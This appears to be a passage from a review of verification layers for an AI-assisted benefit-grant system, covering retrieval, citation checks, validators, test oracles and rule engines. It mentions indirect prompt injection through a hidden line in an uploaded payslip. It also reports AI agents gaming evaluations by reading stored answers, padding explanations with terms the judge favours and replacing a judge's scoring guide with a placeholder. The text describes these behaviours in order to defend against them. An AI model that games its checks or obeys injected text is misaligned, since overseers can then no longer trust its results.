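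Thornton and colleagues tested whether language models could write the access labels once, in advance, using 105 invented documents from a clinic and seven configurations of six models. The models classified the sensitivity of 78 to 86% of documents correctly, but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23 to 80%. Repeating the same labelling five times changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions. The accuracy figures, unlike the instability, depend on one small set of human labels. The clinic has to decide which staff may read a medical record, because the record's text doesn't contain that decision and even a better model could not find it there.

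A document may also have several readers. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the system should check the permissions of everyone who will receive the output. An officer may be allowed to read an anonymous tip about the applicant, but the model that drafts the applicant's letter should not have the tip in its context.

All this software enforces the permissions an organisation has set, which are often too broad. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only files they already have permission to view. But John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many can view far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites and old group memberships. Before AI search, few people had the patience to find those files. A survey by the software company Syskit found that only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft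 365 had completed a permission review (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*).

Access control can also cause a false denial. If an officer has no right to search the disability register and retrieval returns "no entry found", the applicant loses the higher limit. The correct output is "register not searched: no access", which doesn't reveal whether the applicant is registered.

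### Conflicts, gaps and instructions

**Retrieval must not hide conflicts between sources.** Suppose the disability register shows that a registration ended in February, but a letter from the registration office confirms a renewal in March. A search that returns only the best match could settle the case without anyone seeing the conflict. Preferring the newer document does not always work. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking recent documents higher reduced errors by 4.6 to 10.0 points when dates were accurate, but could promote the outdated document when dates were wrong. Retrieval should return both documents and mark the conflict. If a written rule sets which source takes precedence, software can apply it, as long as it records what it set aside.

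**The retrieval layer must not substitute the nearest match for a missing document.** A similarity search returns the nearest passage even when the right document is missing. If a register entry is missing, the search might return a parking permit or the entry of someone with a similar name.

*Commit or Abstain?*, the study of missing court authorities mentioned earlier, measures what models do with such a set of candidates. Its author, Mikail Demir, used 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case whose holding (the point of law it decided) has been blanked out, and the model chooses the holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

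The six language models still picked a holding in many of those items, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best, to 81% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 86% for GPT-4o-mini, the worst. The four decision models picked one in 30 to 61%. The most cautious of them, Jev, also rejected 26% of the items where the correct holding was present, while every language model rejected less than 8%.

Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, at about 1% extra cost. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The best setting depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. When a wrong citation counted ten times as much, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half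 of the items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so larger ones may abstain more often. Demir also tested only one kind of absence, and an overruled case might be harder to recognise. Still, the results are a good reason for the retrieval layer to report "not found" itself. A grant office can require an exact match on the applicant's identity number and the edition of the rules, without relying on the model to judge whether a near match is good enough.

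**No layer may treat retrieved text as an instruction.** An applicant could upload a payslip with a hidden line telling the model to report a lower income. Natanzi and Tang call this attack indirect prompt injection. Retrieval should pass the line on as part of the payslip, with its pointer, but labelling the passage is not enough to stop the attack.

### How often citations fail to support the claim

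A model may retrieve the right document, in force and permitted, and still make claims the document doesn't support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports that 14 models wrote from the web. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. More searching reduced the share of supported claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

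Other measurements also show that cited sources often don't fully support the claims attached to them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 made to real biomedical papers. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven models in which the sources did not fully support 50 to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

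These percentages are not exact, because they depend heavily on who judges. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the same outputs to five automatic judges and got rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the difference came from strict judges rejecting good citations. The strictest recognised only 25% of the claims that people had labelled as supported. Showing the judge only the beginning of a source also multiplied the failure rate several times. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters for their relevance check, and if they did the same for the support check, their figures are too pessimistic. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight model judges scored only 0.65 to 0.75 out of 1 on factual support (an F1 score, which combines missed and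 false detections), while the best reached 0.91 on relevance.

Exact quotations make checking easier, and recent models are good at supplying them. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash backed all of its 612 clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5 did so for about 98% of its 658 claims, and the older GPT-4.1 mini for at most 63%. Software can confirm each quotation instantly, so the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim.

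A model can also attach a real citation to an answer it already had. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed the facts in the retrieved passages so that any answer from memory would contradict them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, answered from memory 35 times and attached a citation every time. The validator would catch a savings balance that was wrong for this reason, but it would miss the outdated rule, because the old edition does give 15,000 and the quotation would match it.

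## Which checks can be deterministic, and what does a pass prove?

If a validator tests only whether the quoted words are in the source, a quotation from an outdated rule passes. Every check has some limit like this. The table arranges the checks by what they can establish. Ordinary software can run the first five, but the last usually needs a model or a person.

| Check | What a pass establishes | An error it catches | An error it misses |
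|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The required fields are there and hold the right type of value | Income given as "just over two thousand" | Income of 2,810 instead of 2,180 |
| Existence of the source | The pointer leads to a real place in the case file | A pointer to page 5 of a three-page bank statement | A pointer to a real page about something else |
| Equality with the source | The value is the one at that place | 2,180 misread as 2,810 | 2,180 copied correctly from a forged payslip |
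| Arithmetic | The figures add up | A garbled scan in which gross pay minus deductions no longer gives net pay | A second job whose payslip nobody submitted |
| Formal constraints | The facts meet every written condition on them | A disability registration that ended before the month of the award | A payslip in someone else's name, if no condition mentions the name |
| Meaning | A reader judges that the source supports the statement | "Has applied for registration" cited as proof of registration | A savings account that no document mentions |

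The misread income of 2,810 is above even the higher limit of 2,600, so the policy engine would have refused the grant. The form check accepts 2,810 because it is a valid number. But the equality check compares 2,810 with line 4 of the payslip, finds 2,180 there, and returns the candidate to the model.

### How far each check reaches

Checks of form are the easiest to pass and prove the least, because output in the right form can still contain wrong values. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, the best model got 83.0% of values exactly right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts, mostly with reasoning switched off. The result for scanned documents is relevant to payslips and bank statements, which often arrive as scans.

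The equality check depends on how the software searches for the value. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a search that tries an exact match, then a fuzzy match that scores similar strings, and then looks near a label such as "Total:". The label helps confirm the figure's role, so an opening balance is less likely to pass as a closing one. Fuzzy matching is useful for names but dangerous for money, because "2,180" and "2,810" share four of their five characters in the same order, and a similarity score could pass an error the check is meant to catch.

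A wrong value can pass an exact-match check. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), a model extracted values from test records and had to support each with a word-for-word quotation. The software kept a wrong value of 65 g because the quoted sentence does state 65 g. Only a special rule about the wording of aborted tests removed it, and the researchers had settled the special rules after looking at the errors. The checks turned the remaining plausible errors into blanks, which later steps can detect, but the system also recovered fewer facts.

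Arithmetic checks can find errors in the source itself. The rule-based checker in *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark on company accounts, runs 11 checks on sums and four on links between statements, and compares consecutive years. By construction, it catches every planted error that breaks one of its rules, but it cannot distinguish these errors from discrepancies already present in real accounts. A payslip with rounded figures could fail for the same reason, so the developer has to allow a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance will pass.

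Before software can check a formal constraint, someone has to translate the condition from ordinary language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on translating informal goals, written by video game testers, into a formal planning language. All six got more than 92% right, and the best got 96%. Newer models probably do better. But if a translation is wrong, the software will test the wrong condition every time.

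A deterministic check can also give the same wrong result every time it runs. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit documents, compared its software verifier with a human expert on 128 decisions. They agreed on 122. The verifier passed three documents that the expert failed, and failed three that the expert passed.

Models can test meaning, but they miss errors and raise false alarms. In *AtomCite* (2026), models checked whether a cited page supports a claim. They flagged about 70 to 90% of the wrong citations, measured against labels from before a human audit. On a pessimistic estimate, their false-alarm rate ranged from 24% to nearly 60%, depending on the set-up. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gets finer scores by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and reports 86.5% on a coding benchmark and 73.3% on a medical one. Such scores are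 useful for ranking candidates, but to decide whether a letter proves a registration, someone still has to choose the minimum score that counts as a yes.

O'Neill's encapsulator, the software that blocks faulty output, has the same gap at the end. After the software tests, the same model, with its context cleared, checks whether the result agrees with the documentation.

### What a pass proves

A pass proves that the candidate conforms to the specification, but not that the candidate is true or that the resulting decision is good.

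Suppose an applicant who earns 2,810 edits the payslip to show 2,180 and adjusts the deductions to match. The income is a number, the pointer leads to line 4, line 4 contains 2,180 and the payslip adds up. Every check has worked as specified, yet the office pays 400 to someone who should get nothing. Comparing the payslip with the employer's payroll records could expose the forgery, but that is another equality check, and it is only as reliable as those records.

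The outcome can also be poor even when the facts are true. An applicant with the same income and registration, but with savings of 16,001 set aside for a wheelchair, loses the higher limit and is refused. No validator can detect that the people who wrote the savings rule would have wanted an exception.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) compares checks on a model's reasoning that take little computation with checksums, the extra digits used to detect whether a message changed in transit. According to the paper, local checks cannot show whether a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises. They can also reject a claim that holds only under the problem's special assumptions.

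Formal proofs are conditional too. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tests five current models on proving that pairs of programs behave identically. A model splits the programs into fragments and states what holds before and after each one. Software then checks each claim and whether the claims together prove the programs equivalent. The paper proves that this method is sound if the checker's rules are sound and any remaining assumptions are true.

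On 146 tasks, both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna ended with an accepted proof, but steps that the model had assumed and left to a separate check covered 6.6% of the program statements for Sol and 76.6% for Luna. A result of "accepted" doesn't show this difference, so the validator in the grant office should also record its assumptions, for example "income matches payslip; payslip not checked with employer".

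### The propose-and-verify loop

A validator that explains why it rejected a candidate can also help the model produce a better one. In Moghaddam's procedure for repairing argument graphs, for example, the model proposes a candidate, and outside software either accepts it or returns its errors.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes an early general version, in which critics check the model's plans. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each step is possible and whether the plan reaches its goal. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may themselves be models. A controller combines the criticism into the next prompt, which can range from "try again" to a list of everything wrong. The system outputs a plan only if every hard critic accepts it. People help write the critics' rules but take no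 part in the individual rounds.

The hard critics make the system sound: if they are correct, no invalid plan gets through. How often the system produces a plan depends on the model. In Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, feedback raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, the rate reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. The few plans that got through were still valid. For messier problems, Kambhampati and colleagues expect a critic to give only a "no objection" certificate from its own point of view. A grant that passes a savings check has been approved only in this limited sense.

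They insisted on outside critics because models of the time judged their own work poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model acting as verifier accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that self-criticism often left the answers worse than the first guess. It also found that having a sound verifier pick a correct answer from many guesses worked well, even without any criticism. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that the small model GPT-4o-mini, in a loop with a verifier, reached 97% in one planning domain for $2.48.

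The first half of the 2024 title is now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly made planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. Corrêa and colleagues still used a validation tool to check which plans were correct.

External verification still helps models that plan well. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, feedback from the checker raised the share of accepted proofs from 56.4% to 80%, and to above 97% for the two strongest models. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), models write mathematical certificates, which a solver and the proof checker Lean then test. The full loop verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 from a single proposal. Models have also become better verifiers but still make mistakes. Of 411 claims that a solver had refuted, the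 models in Wang and colleagues' study accepted 27, or 6.6%. The tasks differ too much to compare this result directly with the 38 of 45 from 2023.

More attempts cannot make up for a weak validator. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the limit. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the validator accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. If the model makes many independent attempts and the system picks at random among those that pass, the chance that the chosen answer is right approaches:

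τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a validator accepts every correct value and one in five wrong values. If the model reads a clear payslip correctly 90% of the time, retrying after rejections can raise the chance of ending with the correct value to about 98% at most. For a blurred payslip that the model reads correctly half the time, the limit is about 83%, however often it retries. Raising these limits requires a validator that accepts fewer wrong values or a model that reads more accurately.

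Switching to a stronger model also changes the validator's error rate. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of programming tasks and looked only at their wrong programs. The share that passed the standard tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These are old models, but the explanation is probably general: a strong model makes fewer mistakes, and those mistakes look more like correct answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that weaker models are still less accurate after filtering by incomplete tests, because they write so many more wrong programs. An office that replaces its model should measure its validator's error rate again.

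### What makes a verdict count as correct?

Software testers call the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one. It separates three questions that the literature tends to mix: what form the oracle has, what mechanism computes the verdict, and where the oracle's authority comes from. Authority here means whatever someone would cite to defend a pass or a fail.

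They distinguish seven sources of authority. For a test that expects an award of 400, these would be:

- a specification, such as the written grant rules
- the current program or its existing tests, which say what it does now
- a second implementation, ideally one that other people wrote independently
- an earlier version of the program
- criteria that a person supplies for this one judgement
- signs of failure that need no explanation, such as a crash
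- the model's own knowledge, with nothing outside it to consult

How much trust a test deserves depends on where its expected value came from. Three deterministic tests can contain the same line, "award = 400". One developer may have worked out the number from the rules, another may have used a model's guess, and a third may have copied it from the program under test, in which case the test will pass even if the program's number is wrong. "LLM as a judge" likewise describes only how a check is done, and a judge that compares an award with the written rules deserves more trust than one relying on what the model learned in training.

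In the review, 35 of the 83 studies relied mainly on a specification, 17 on the current program or its tests, and 17 on the model's own knowledge. Just over half reached their verdicts without any external specification. That is convenient for undocumented software, but a grant office has written rules, so it doesn't have that reason to work without a specification. Mughal and Bilal describe their ranking of sources as conceptual and accept that a faulty specification can be worse than a well-tested second program.

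Oracles too weak to catch the fault came up in 38 studies, and oracles that are too strict in only 11. Only 13 studies tested an oracle by planting faults to see whether it caught them. An office can do this with little effort. It can swap two digits in an income, cite a page that doesn't exist or change the name on a payslip, then see which checks catch the error. Changing the name would reveal the condition missing from the table.

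### When a check and a model disagree

A system that uses both software checks and model reviewers needs a rule for when they disagree. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes one after several months of running automatic loops in production. In these loops, one model rewrites another's instructions, a judge model scores the results, and the system keeps whatever scores best. Most of the work was reviewing contracts and checking policy compliance.

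Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the catalogue has twelve entries, and sorts them by where the evaluation went wrong.

The judge gave 4 out of 5 to a program library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the library's error handling as defensive. In another case, a contract contained a forbidden 36-month term and a stray semicolon. An agent correctly flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

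A model assigned to rewrite a judge's scoring guide replaced the entire guide with a placeholder. The software around the judge could not read the resulting output, so it substituted a score of 3 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original judge's were (an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96), so the system adopted the placeholder as the new guide.

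A data error in the reference answers marked a faulty contract as compliant. The loop then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions because following them lowered the score.

Agents can pass a check by gaming it. On one set of contracts, agents scored 100% when they found stored answers in their working folder and 68.1% when they had no access to them. In another case, a rewriting model filled an agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. This raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more precisely than before.

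Four rounds of rewriting the judge's guide lowered its exact agreement with the reference scores from 46.3% to 42.6%. Having the judge give its reasons before its score, with no other change, raised agreement to 51.9%. The reference scores are an imperfect standard because most came from a model that Wahi's team had calibrated on human scores.

Wahi's answer has five layers, in a narrower sense of the word than the six layers of a decision system:

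1. Agents run without file access or stored results, so they cannot look up the answers.
2. The models that diagnose failures, draft changes and review them have no tools and no memory of earlier rounds. No component both proposes and applies a change.
3. Software tests each draft before a model reviews it. It counts the edits and examples, looks for instructions to use tools, and confirms that the output format is unchanged.
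4. The system sets aside some test cases that the models never see, to show whether an improvement carries over.
5. Some test cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score starts an investigation.

The order of authority is the most useful part for a grant office. The system applies a change only if the software checks and the reviewing model both approve it. In Wahi's words, "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse". The model can still reject a change that the software accepts. The system then reruns the tests and reverses the change if the pass rate has dropped.

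Suppose the model reports 2,810, the payslip shows 2,180, and a reviewing model approves the higher figure because it might include overtime. The software check still rejects the mismatch, and the reviewing model can't overrule it. If the figures match but the reviewing model notices that the payslip carries another person's name, it can block the candidate output. The software check also takes almost no compute, so it makes sense to run it first.

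Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversals by the deterministic gates over about 50 rounds. In six of these, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that the model's approval was not enough, but weaker evidence that the gates work. The 13 include the placeholder incident, which Wahi says only a human audit caught, and on some test sets a judge model decides what counts as a pass when the tests run again. Wahi did not compare the system with one without the gates, all the models came from one family, and most test sets had fewer than 20 cases.

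Strict precedence also makes mistakes in the checks more harmful. Wahi's rewriting model was allowed to add up to three examples, but the gate rejected any rewrite that added more than one, so the model could follow its instructions and still fail. If a validator rejects a genuine payslip because the employer uses an unusual layout, no model can overrule it, and the applicant may be wrongly denied. The office needs a way for an officer to examine the payslip and for the developer to correct the check.

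Wahi's scheme has no deterministic remedy for three of the failures. In one, a judge ranks a semicolon above a three-year commitment. In another, a judge fails a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference. Software can confirm that a refusal letter quotes the right savings limit, but it cannot tell whether the letter puts the reason that matters before a trivial one.

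## Should a model or a rule engine apply the rules?

Once the validator has accepted an applicant's income, savings and disability registration, the system has to apply the grant rules to them. It can use a language model, which reads the rules and the facts together, or a policy engine, which runs the rules as a program.

The six-layer design uses a rule engine. Each version of the rules has a number and an effective date, and a named body owns the rules and must approve every version. A model may draft the code for a new rule, so long as it does not put that rule into force or amend an existing one, since both require the body's approval.

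This approach, called "rules as code", is much older than language models. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. The Dutch government's environmental permit site runs on similar rules today. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) describes one that needs only four yes-or-no answers. The owner of a wind turbine must notify the authorities if it generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, doesn't belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and doesn't stand in the North Sea.

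### The grant rule as a chain of exceptions

The grant rule has the same kind of structure, with one exception nested inside another. The income limit is 2,000, unless the applicant has a registered disability, unless their savings exceed 16,000. Suppose a new edition adds a third "unless": the savings condition doesn't apply to someone who is saving for a mobility aid such as a wheelchair. As a formula, the higher limit of 2,600 applies if:

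disability AND (savings ≤ 16,000 OR saving for a mobility aid)

The table shows three applicants, each with a monthly income of 2,180 and a registered disability, and what happens if a reader stops reading one clause too early.

| Applicant | Correct result | Result after stopping too early |
|---|---|---|
| Savings of 15,400 | Award of 400 | Refusal, because 2,180 exceeds 2,000 |
| Savings of 16,400 | Refusal | Award of 400, because of the disability |
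| Savings of 16,400, for a wheelchair | Award of 400 | Refusal, because of the savings |

The first row is the original applicant. Each missed clause reverses the answer. An engine evaluates the whole formula every time, but it can still give a wrong answer if someone wrote the formula incorrectly.

### Do models read the chain to the end?

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared eight language models with a rule engine on 225 scenarios of this type. All three work for Aethis, which sells the engine, and they wrote the benchmark's reference rules. The engine ran those same rules, so the models' errors are more informative than its perfect score, which shows only that it ran the rules correctly.

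Of the scenarios, 99 concerned two real requirements for British citizenship, 68 an invented law on spacecraft crews, and 58 an invented insurance policy for construction projects. Each model received the full text of the rules and the applicant's facts as labelled values, with no advice about exceptions. It answered each scenario three times, and the majority answer counted. Not every model was tested on every part.

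The strongest models made no errors on the citizenship requirements, which have several alternative routes but no deep nesting. The spacecraft law, which has exceptions to its exceptions, was harder. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt.

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right and rejected a qualified applicant in each of the other seven. One was a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rejected this applicant in every run, apparently treating the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. Simpson and colleagues ran Opus ten more times on each of the seven scenarios it failed and got no correct answers, so a majority vote would not have helped. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right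 but missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios.

The paper calls the failure to nest the "unless" clauses correctly "exception chain collapse". A related failure, "exemption anchoring", occurs when a model discounts the alternative routes after the main one has failed. For example, a model might refuse the grant applicant because 2,180 exceeds 2,000.

Simpson and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with a prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and to watch for chains of exceptions. Opus 4.6 then wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it also wrongly accepted 20, including some with 499 flight hours. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 made one more error than before. This was only one prompt, and a different one might work better.

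### The same name, a different model

In April, Simpson and colleagues repeated parts of the test with what they describe as the same prompt and test software, and got different results.

| Model and test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74, with 16 scenarios added |
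| Claude Opus 4.7, spacecraft | Not tested | 68 of 68 |

The providers had not announced a new version under any of the old names. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-5.3, so nobody could repeat the test on that model.

The changes for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are small enough to be chance, but the change for Opus 4.6 is not, because that model had failed the same seven scenarios every time. The most likely explanation is a silent update by the provider, but an undetected difference between the two tests is also possible. Simpson and colleagues had already found a fault in their test software that scored GPT-5.3 at 27% instead of 64%, and they withdrew another result because they could not reproduce it.

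They then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right with reasoning effort set to low, and 19 at the default setting, which involved no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. All three imperfect runs approved the same claim, which the policy did not cover. The remaining failures are rare, but they can affect several models at once and can depend on a setting that few users look at.

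The most independent test used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions that other researchers wrote. These questions are in prose, so the engine could not answer them alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each case and filled in the facts, and the engine then applied a coded version of the rule. This combination got 900 of 949 cases right, compared with 879 for Opus 4.7 alone, 871 for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 595 for GPT-5.4 alone.

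The GPT-5.4 result is weak evidence of how well the model applies rules. With LegalBench's standard prompt, the model answered "yes" to almost every question on one task. When Simpson and colleagues removed the worked examples from that prompt, its score on the task rose from 53.9% to 92.9%.

The lead over the two Claude models also depends on the choice of tasks. Simpson and colleagues chose three tasks because their rules have several parts, which suits the engine, and had seen the test cases while adjusting their rules. On those three, the combination got 96 of 99 right, Opus 4.7 got 88 and Sonnet 4.6 got 75. On six tasks drawn at random, the combination got 804 of 850 right, Opus 4.7 got 791 and Sonnet 4.6 got 796, and the combination's lead over each model was not statistically significant. The engine also helped the stronger model less, raising Opus 4.7's score on questions about hearsay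 evidence by 3.2 points and Sonnet 4.6's by 13.8.

### DGF-Bench: single reviews and complete routes

Newer models do better still when they receive the facts in a tidy form. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) tested three of them on DGF-Bench (short for "digital governance framework"), which imitates the reviews a project passes before a company buys, connects or builds software. A program generated 300 fictional projects, each with a file of designs, contracts and test records. Each project goes through five or six reviews, such as procurement, legal and security, for a total of 1,700.

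For each review, the model returns one of five decisions, from "go" to "no go", and lists the problems it found, the evidence for each and the actions required. It also marks the decision as authorised or not. A review passes only if every part is right, including word-for-word quotations from the evidence, and a route passes only if all its reviews pass. Canale also ran an ordinary rule program on the same projects.

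| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Rule program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 100% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Reviews passed | 95.0% | 83.3% | 74.2% | 100% |
| Complete routes passed | 76.9% | 42.3% | 24.7% | 100% |
| Projects passed three times out of three | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | Not repeated |

Much of the gap between the pass rates for reviews and routes arises because the chance of at least one error grows with each review. If a model passes 95% of reviews and its errors are independent, it passes six in a row with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The measured route rates are slightly higher than this calculation gives, because errors tend to fall in the same projects. An organisation that tests each step of a process separately can easily overestimate how often the whole process will be right.

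The type of error matters too. Gemini made the correct decision in all 1,694 reviews that Canale could score, and its 85 failures all concerned evidence. In one, it correctly found that a required gateway was missing but quoted two values from the record in reverse order. When Canale accepted differences in order and number format, Gemini's share of complete routes rose from 76.9% to 95.0%. Having software copy the quotations would prevent most of these failures without a better model.

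The other two models made some substantive errors. GPT-5.6 Luna approved a legal review although a data-processing agreement was missing. DeepSeek had to submit an answer when it reached a limit, and it submitted a placeholder "go" where the rules required "no go". A system that fails closed would not have submitted an approval when it reached the limit.

The rule program's perfect score depends on Canale having supplied the policies as executable rules and the relevant facts as structured data. The same rule system defined the correct answers. The program never had to find a fact in a document or decide what a written policy meant. The result shows that applying the rules needs no language model once somebody has done that work, but not that a rule program could run the reviews from the original files.

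Canale shows the limit with two versions of one project. All 26 Word documents have the same text in both, but a separate data file gives the supplier check a different status, which changes the correct decision from "go" to "rework". No person, model or program could get both versions right from the Word documents alone.

The models received the same structured facts, so DGF-Bench doesn't measure their advantage in reading messy files either. Canale proposes comparing structured facts with documents, and executable policies with prose, but has not yet run that experiment. The paper also calculates how much work such a system would leave for people, which is separate from its accuracy.

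A model can also apply a rule correctly in a test and then break it while pursuing a goal. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) paired single questions about sales rules with conversations that required the same rules. Eight models complied in 89.9 to 99.1% of the single questions but in only 3.0 to 17.3% of the conversations. GPT-5 mini, for example, correctly distinguished a confirmed price from possible later fees, but in the paired conversation kept offering to check the fees after the customer had asked it to stop selling. The gap overstates the problem, because a conversation counted as compliant only if it also reached a proper end within six turns, and the models were mostly small or old. The result is still a reason not to infer from a written test how a model will apply the savings limit halfway through a conversation with a desperate applicant.

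### Turning the rules into code

An engine moves the difficulty to an earlier step, because someone has to translate the written rules into a program.

Language models can help with the translation, but early results were modest. In *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman describe four experiments at Georgetown University in 2024 and 2025 that used commercial models to turn the rules of two American benefit programmes, SNAP (food assistance) and Medicaid (health cover), into summaries, pseudocode or working code. The models could support the process, but any policy with complex logic still needed outside knowledge and repeated human correction. The models did best with detailed prompts and simple policies, according to the summary in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which covers rules from seven states.

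The most dangerous errors are the ones that go unnoticed. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews code that a model wrote in January 2024. When the model invented a function, the program failed to run, so the mistake was obvious. For three other statements, the program ran and produced plausible but wrong output, and nobody noticed the errors until the paper was being prepared.

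Later models still make such errors. Graus used GPT-5.1, with its reasoning switched off, to draft new versions of 95 decision models behind the Dutch permit site from the text of the law. On average, the drafts gave the same result as the official versions in only 51 to 53% of test scenarios. Telling GPT-5.1 which inputs and outputs to use made its drafts much closer in structure to the official versions. But a similar structure did not guarantee the same results, so an expert who only looks over the code could approve a wrong draft.

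Tests therefore have to compare results, and someone has to supply the correct ones. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) shows how much the source of those answers matters. It tested whether programs could determine if a Korean company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise on a given date, using 10,901 statements from companies' annual reports as the answers. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the right provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's own reading of the law 98.9% of the time, but with the companies' statements only 89.0% of the time. Bae's handwritten program agreed with the statements 89.1% of the time. The model had reproduced Bae's reading almost perfectly, including where it differs from what companies report.

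Mistranslation explains only part of the remaining 11%. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third appeared to come from conditions on company ownership that Bae's program leaves out, and about a quarter from a grace period that the company had used up before the data began. The companies assessed themselves, so some of their statements may also be wrong.

A program can also give correct results by applying the wrong rule. In 2015 new size limits came into force in Korea, and a transitional provision let many companies keep their old status until March 2018. One generated program lacked this provision but gave the companies the same status by applying an ordinary three-year grace period. Its results were correct for reports up to 2017, so only later reports could expose the mistake. A grant office that tests its code only on last year's cases could miss this kind of error.

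Besides replaying old cases, the office can have experts write scenarios with known answers, including unusual ones. Simpson and colleagues do this, and block a new version of the rules until it passes every scenario. For the grant, the scenarios should include savings of exactly 16,000 and of 16,001, each with and without a wheelchair. Bae also mentions earlier work that uses a solver to find inputs on which different models' translations of the same provision disagree. The office could have two models draft the code separately and search for an applicant whom one draft accepts and the other refuses, which would mean that one draft is wrong or the rule has two readings.

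### Vague terms and silent interpretations

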